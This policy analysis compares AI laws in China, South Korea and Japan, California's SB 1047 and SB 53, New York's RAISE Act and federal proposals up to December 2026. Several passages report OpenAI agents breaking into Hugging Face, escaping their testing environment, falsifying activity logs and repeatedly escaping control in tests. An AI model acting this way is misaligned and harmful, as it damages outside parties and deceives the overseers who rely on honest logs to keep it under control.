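The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. That October the legislature's standing committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law instead. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as a shift from a stalled plan for a single AI law towards a more flexible approach.

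The new article promises state support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical standards, stronger risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). These are all tasks for the state, and the article gives developers no specific duty. The rest of the amendment has more force. It raises the maximum penalty to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*, and extends the law's reach abroad.

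Chinese agencies needed a comprehensive law less than most governments did, because they could already keep a chatbot off the market. A single law would have forced them to agree on definitions and divide up responsibilities, and would have been harder to revise as the technology changed. It might also have worried the companies the government hoped would catch up with American rivals.

Officials have since returned to the idea. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Three days later the standing committee finished a session in which it adopted laws on subjects from corruption to Antarctica and ratified an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border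 corruption* (2026) does not list an AI law among those adopted.

### What made passage possible

The AI Basic Act combines regulation with industrial promotion, which gave South Korean legislators a reason to vote for it. It supports data centres, training data and small companies, so members who disliked its duties could not vote against it without also opposing help for a favoured industry. This combination can also divide critics. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises the labelling rules and compute threshold as blunt but broadly approves of the industrial policy. Promotion was not enough by itself, because the 2023 bill also contained it and lapsed. By late 2024 the EU had adopted its own law and the Korean bill no longer included the disputed principle, and either change may have mattered as much.

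Japan's Act consists almost entirely of measures to promote AI, which helps to explain why a minority government could pass it in three months. Because the Act imposes no binding duties, it is weaker evidence that promotional measures help to pass binding duties.

Low penalties reduce the incentive to fight a bill. If a bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing and would force a developer to spend $2 million a year, preventing it is worth up to $600,000 a year by the formula for voluntary agreements. If the developer expects to ignore the duty and pay $20,000 a year in fines instead, preventing it is worth only $6,000 a year. Companies that intend to comply anyway have more reason to object to the paperwork than to the fine.

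Letting officials write the details also gives legislators less to argue about. South Korean legislators did not have to agree on a compute threshold, whereas the EU's negotiators did. China went furthest in leaving the details to officials. The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final version on 10 July. Companies still had some influence. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version asks them to take effective steps to improve its truth and accuracy.

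The disadvantage is that officials can weaken such rules almost as easily as they wrote them. A South Korean government could exempt the next generation of models by issuing a decree that raises the compute threshold, without asking the Assembly to repeal anything.

### Are these laws too weak to matter?

Critics of the South Korean Act have a strong case that its enforcement is weak, as Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. ITIF complains instead that the Act's reporting requirements are burdensome. Both can be right, because a law can be expensive to comply with and still be weakly enforced. That is bad for safety, since careful companies then bear most of the cost.

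Supporters of starting with a weak law can reply that it gives an authority powers, staff and experience that legislators can build on. South Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would require companies to set limits on what AI agents may do. But amendments can also loosen the law, and one of the nine would exempt simple editing from the labelling rules. None of these changes had passed when 안 wrote.

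China has strengthened its Cybersecurity Law, but slowly. The law was enacted in 2016, and its first amendment took effect in 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

Japan fits the reply better. The AI Promotion Act required the government to review how the Act was working, and the review had evidence of non-cooperation because officials had tried to use Article 16. Eighteen months after the Diet passed the Act, the government had an outline of penalties. But Australia reached a similar point in the same month without any AI statute, so the year's cyberattacks may have contributed more than the Japanese Act did. A weak law can also delay a stronger one by letting ministers claim that they have already acted. In Japan any such delay seems to have been short, but the companies that refused to cooperate will face no penalty for refusing again until the Diet passes the amendment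 and it takes effect.

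## How California and New York passed the first American frontier laws

California and New York imposed the first binding American duties on frontier developers, because Congress had not imposed any. In both states, the legislature approved a stronger bill than the governor would accept. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. New York's governor signed her state's bill in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it.

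### Why a state's law can act nationwide

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the state's courts and attorney general can easily reach them. Developers also train a model once and offer it everywhere, so they could hardly run separate safety programmes for users in California and Texas. One state's law can therefore change what a company does throughout the country.

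The political scientist David Vogel described a related "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers met California's strict emission limits so they could sell cars there, and other states then copied the limits. Frontier developers have a similar commercial reason to comply. Moving their headquarters would probably not exempt them, because California's law does not depend on where a developer is based. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, California's law may apply to activity outside the state, whereas New York's covers only activity within it.

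American courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. Congress could still override both states' AI laws, but had not done so by early December 2026.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

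OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. They argued that it would make developers answer for what other people did with their models, and that Congress should set any such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

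Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden any governor's veto in more than forty years. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

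The objection about size was probably not decisive. The law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from the main duties.

### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose guiding idea was "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, since they know most about the models, and publish evidence that outsiders could check. The experts favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment, but took no position on any particular bill.

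Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The timing suggests the experts' report mattered a great deal. Newsom had commissioned it, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed its advice. In Kingdon's terms, the report supplied the ready proposal, but the policy window opened because the governor had changed his position, not because of an accident.

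Legislators did not follow all the advice. The July version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but amendments in September removed that requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the result as a shift from direct mandates towards transparency.

Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, although it still preferred federal rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed it. Support from a leading developer made it harder for opponents to claim that the duties were unworkable. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

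### What SB 53 dropped and kept

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | No general duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Audits | Every year, by a third party | No duty |
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
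| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

**Liability for harm.** Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been:

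0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is one hundredth of that, and it applies to failures such as not publishing a document or not following the company's own framework. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they must show what reasonable care required. SB 1047 would have made that easier by putting the duty of care into a statute.

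The Future of Privacy Forum notes that critics called SB 1047's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch," infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The requirement would probably have burdened developers less than its reputation suggested, because the final text covered only copies that the developer controlled. A company that had published a model's weights would not have had to switch off other people's copies.

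SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in 2026. SB 53 only requires large developers to say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The core of what remained was the safety framework. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage because a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

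The developer must explain in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and protects unreleased weights. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may redact trade secrets, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

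SB 53 went beyond what most companies had promised by requiring large developers to report the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must send a confidential summary of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's law is unclear on how far it covers internal use, and Britain has no comparable duty.

California's law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or a full catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s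 to Finish Line*, counted the narrow rule on hacking among the concessions that followed industry lobbying.

Developers may not punish covered employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the Act or a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed both who was eligible for protection and what they could disclose. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

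### How New York rewrote its bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the bill applied to models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million in computation. It would have required large developers to have a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

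This ban made the bill considerably stronger than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the ban because it would have let the state act against a company that failed to protect the public, even if the company had followed its own published policy. But a court would have had to decide which risks were "unreasonable", possibly years after the release.

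Industry opposition extended to Bores himself, who was running for Congress. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president chose him as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. She thought it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

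In a New York procedure called a chapter amendment, the governor signs a bill as it stands, and legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on that basis on 19 December 2025. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the text she signed still had the old cost thresholds. Legislators could in principle have kept the stronger law by not passing the amendment, but a governor who no longer trusted them could have vetoed their later bills.

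They kept the agreement. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Senate had approved it by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki.

The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and took most of its definitions from California. It replaced the cost threshold for large developers with a revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million rather than $10 million, and each later one $3 million rather than $30 million.

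New York kept two advantages over California: a shorter deadline for incident reports, which The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) gives as 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. If changes in training methods make 10^26 FLOP a poor measure of the frontier, the legislature will have to pass another bill, which may face the same opposition.

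| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Threshold for the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | 72 hours |
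| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California counts computation from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model, and SB 53's penalties do not apply to them. For a company that has just crossed the threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent.

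### Compliance in the first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The two sides disagreed about whether the framework required the safeguards for any model with dangerous hacking skills, or only for one that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, and companies have a reason to write vague frameworks if they can be penalised for breaking them.

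The same group complained again in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such complaints resemble the one about Google's late safety report in 2025, which nobody had the authority to resolve. California's attorney general has the authority to resolve the complaints about OpenAI, but had not announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

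At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53's incident-reporting duty. According to Mission Local's report on the hearing, the law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta that were disclosed later. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

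The official's reading of the statute is defensible, since nobody was hurt. But the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and a stricter official might have argued that this was deception that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law was meant to give the state evidence about dangerous models, but it did not produce a report on the year's best-known example.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its annual audits would have begun only in 2026 and an auditor might not have finished the first one by July.

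Audits might at least have produced a fuller account afterwards. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only 18 days of events, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a statutory mandate would have had less reason to accept such terms, though the company would still have paid for the audit.

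### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two legal bases.

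The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, including breaches of other statutes. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled people about its safeguards. But neither argument depends on SB 53 or its thresholds for compute and for risk to more than 50 people.

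The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta is asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The complaint gives a reason to doubt that general law is enough, though opponents of frontier laws could cite the suit as evidence that it is. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. He would not have had to ask if a statute had required a report on each loss of control. It is also unsettled whether testing a model can be a public nuisance.

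### Strength against passage

Critics of SB 53 say its main duties only write existing practice into law. The legislators who passed it partly agreed, acknowledging in the statute's findings that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice. The law sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so one that scored badly against other industries' risk management could still comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a company can change its obligations by publishing a new policy.

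Legislators replied that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A law also stops a company from quietly abandoning a practice when a competitor does. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify the change, and until then it can face a financial penalty for breaching the existing framework. This reply is persuasive for disclosure but weaker for safety, because a developer can openly adopt a lax framework and follow it.

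Supporters of compromise can also argue that a bill half as strong is the better choice if it is more than twice as likely to become law. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so its chance of becoming law in 2025 may have been close to zero. New York's case is less clear because nobody knows whether Hochul would have vetoed the RAISE Act. The comparison also leaves out the effects a failed bill can have. SB 1047 led to the expert report and probably made SB 53 look moderate to companies that would otherwise have fought it harder.

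How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone strengthens the weaker law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request came about a week before the legislative session ended, which left little time to act on it.

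Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. By 1 January 2027, California's agencies must start publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which will provide the first official evidence. If few incidents met the threshold in 2026, legislators should not take a short incident summary as a sign that little went wrong.

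## Why Congress has not passed a federal frontier law

California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws by December 2026, but Congress had not. Many members of Congress wanted a federal law, as did some of the companies it would regulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), noted in August that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The main disagreement was over how a federal law should affect the state laws.

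### Counting the veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory of legislative deadlock in *Veto Players* (2002). Each veto player compares a proposal with the status quo rather than its own ideal law, and agrees only if it prefers the proposal. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can defeat the status quo the "winset" of the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set usually shrinks as the players' views move apart. If the set is empty, no proposal passes, even if every player dislikes the status quo.

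The veto players for a federal law are the House, the Senate and the president. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills.

A House committee chair who ignores a bill usually kills it, because members rarely manage to force a bill out of committee by petition. A majority of the House can do so, which means committees are not veto players in the strict sense. House leaders also decide which bills reach the floor.

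The number of vetoes cannot be the whole explanation, because the same Congress passed other contested laws. News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026) reports that an overhaul of energy permits passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on 3 December. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such fakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). These bills faced the same veto players as a frontier law, but did not require Congress to settle who should regulate the developers.

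### Preemption as the price of a law

Developers want one national rule, and only Congress can override state laws to create one. Supporters of the state laws will usually consider an override only in exchange for strong federal duties. Most federal proposals since 2025 have been attempts to find terms both sides would accept.

Suppose supporters of state law would lose 6 points from a broad override and the industry's allies would gain 4. For each unit of federal duties, the supporters would gain 1 point and the allies would lose 1.

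supporters of state law agree if federal duties > 6

the industry's allies agree if federal duties < 4

No law satisfies both. If the override covered only frontier safety laws, the supporters might lose only 2, while the industry's allies might still gain 3, since these are the laws that frontier developers most want replaced. A law with duties between 2 and 3 would then pass. The numbers are invented to illustrate how narrowing the override can allow a bill to pass.

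These numbers also show why state laws give their supporters something to bargain with. If more states legislate and an override becomes worth 7 to the industry's allies, the two sides could agree on even the broad version, with duties set between 6 and 7. This assumes that supporters would still accept duties of 6 in exchange. They may ask for more, because they would have more state law to lose.

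### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

The first attempt to block state AI laws offered supporters of those laws nothing in return. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision placed no duties on developers and created no regulator.

Republican leaders used a budget bill for the moratorium on state AI laws because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority. Each provision in the bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of that money would have had to suspend their AI laws.

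This procedure removed the need for Democratic votes, but Republicans were divided over the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

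The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because its supporters had already lost by the time of the vote and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republicans were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to put it in the annual defence bill but dropped the attempt in early December.

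### The executive order against state laws

Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. In an order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

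A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, which is difficult when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. The order imposed no duties on developers.

It did not stop the states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its frontier law in 2026. But it may have made some legislators more cautious about introducing bills, though there is no way to count how many bills were held back.

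### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that was the first serious bipartisan offer of a trade. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that policy on such a technology would last only "if it's written by both parties".

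The draft's main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these companies would have had to publish safety frameworks that included how they managed catastrophic risk from internal use. They could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also contained standards on auditing and whistleblowers. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new standards.

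In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its override was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Many Democrats took a similar view. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft on the day it appeared. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the override.

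The sponsors also had trouble among Republicans. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted the legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, rather than from Obernolte.

Lieu promised that his commission would have its own framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". This suggests a cause of delay besides the number of veto players. A party that expects to win the next election can reasonably reject a bill it slightly prefers to the status quo, because it hopes to write a better one a few months later.

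### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed their proposal and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Rep. Trahan's press release quoted a supporter who cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment that week. The timing helped publicize the bill, but the June draft shows that the proposal was largely ready before the break-in.

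The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts their developers in three tiers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives these thresholds, which count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
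| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed verifier continuing access |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong. Its author had complained about an "Ilya loophole" in the June draft, which would have placed no obligations on a rich company without revenue. The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. The new bill closes only part of the loophole. A company that spends $5 billion on AI but earns less than $50 million stays in the lowest tier, so it must report incidents but does not need a framework or an audit.

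The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers. California's law has no such minimum requirements. Each developer pays its own verifier, which can make the verifier reluctant to upset its client. The bill partly addresses this by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had already reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

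The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This standard could allow a great deal. Suppose that a model is certain to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes a plain comparison of expected values by $40 billion. Aviation and nuclear regulators generally limit the chance of a disaster itself, and do not allow an aircraft a higher risk of crashing because it is profitable. The Under Secretary might interpret the standard more strictly, but developers would have a good argument against that interpretation.

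Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 90-day breach could cost $90 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days after a preliminary finding, or 90 days after a full finding, with the option to renew. Defying a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

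No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would significantly limit the administration, which ARI says was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" using unspecified criteria. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes the government for lifting export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining what had changed. A president who can already hold up a release informally has less need for a statute, and may see one with deadlines, written findings and court review as a loss of power.

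The override of state law is narrower than in June. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits, verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the official summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and credited the narrower override and the audits.

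Critics have good reason to object that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a regulator would often have to lower the threshold to keep equally dangerous models covered, and only Congress could do that.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Four of the bill's six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, but the chairman controls that committee's agenda. The bill had not passed by early December and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

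### The Senate negotiations

In September three senators were working on a stricter proposal: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based mainly on what aides said. The bill would cover the most advanced models and require developers to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a "duty of care" like the one in the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

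This trade differed from the one in the House bill, which would let officials suspend a model in an emergency but would not make them responsible for stopping unsafe releases in general. Cruz could get a bill through committee and Thune could put it on the Senate floor, so the group included two of the people best able to block it.

When Reuters reported the talks, the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they had not published a text or a scale of penalties. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing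 congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

| Attempt | Main duties on developers | Regulator | Highest penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | None | States could lose broadband money | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None | States could lose broadband money | Lawsuits against states |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks and audits | State attorneys general share enforcement | $1 million a day | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
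| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers | Commerce Department | $10 million a day | Override of frontier safety duties |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care; government can block a model | Disputed | Not published | Override of state AI laws |

The other two frontier proposals, the SAFE AI Act in the House and the MONITOR Act in the Senate, came later in the session, which left Congress little time to pass them.

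### Should Congress override the states?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, which clearly includes frontier models. A dangerous model is just as dangerous in one state as in another. California has about 12 per cent of the country's people, but its legislature can in effect set rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote in its elections. The federal government can also test a model against classified information about nuclear weapons or hacking that no state has, and it could hardly send the results to fifty state agencies.

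Overlapping laws also take up safety staff's time. An engineer who prepares three versions of an incident report has less time to deal with the incident. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say one of its purposes is to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So far, state frontier laws differ little, because New York copied most of California's definitions. A developer can generally comply with both states' laws by following the stricter rule on each point. The argument against a patchwork will become much stronger if states begin to require incompatible tests.

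Preemption may also be the only concession Congress can offer that would get developers to accept strong duties. If so, supporters of state law who reject any preemption are choosing the current state laws over a tougher federal one. That could be a poor choice if the federal law were the FRONTIER Act, since California law lacks the Act's minimum standards for frameworks and its compulsory audits.

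Opponents of preemption can reasonably reply that Congress will probably be slow to update rules on frontier AI, given its own record. Political objections to a federal agency had held up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyber threats, so the June draft included that renewal. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said that the draft would turn the floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. If the federal rules then proved too weak, states could not pass stricter ones.

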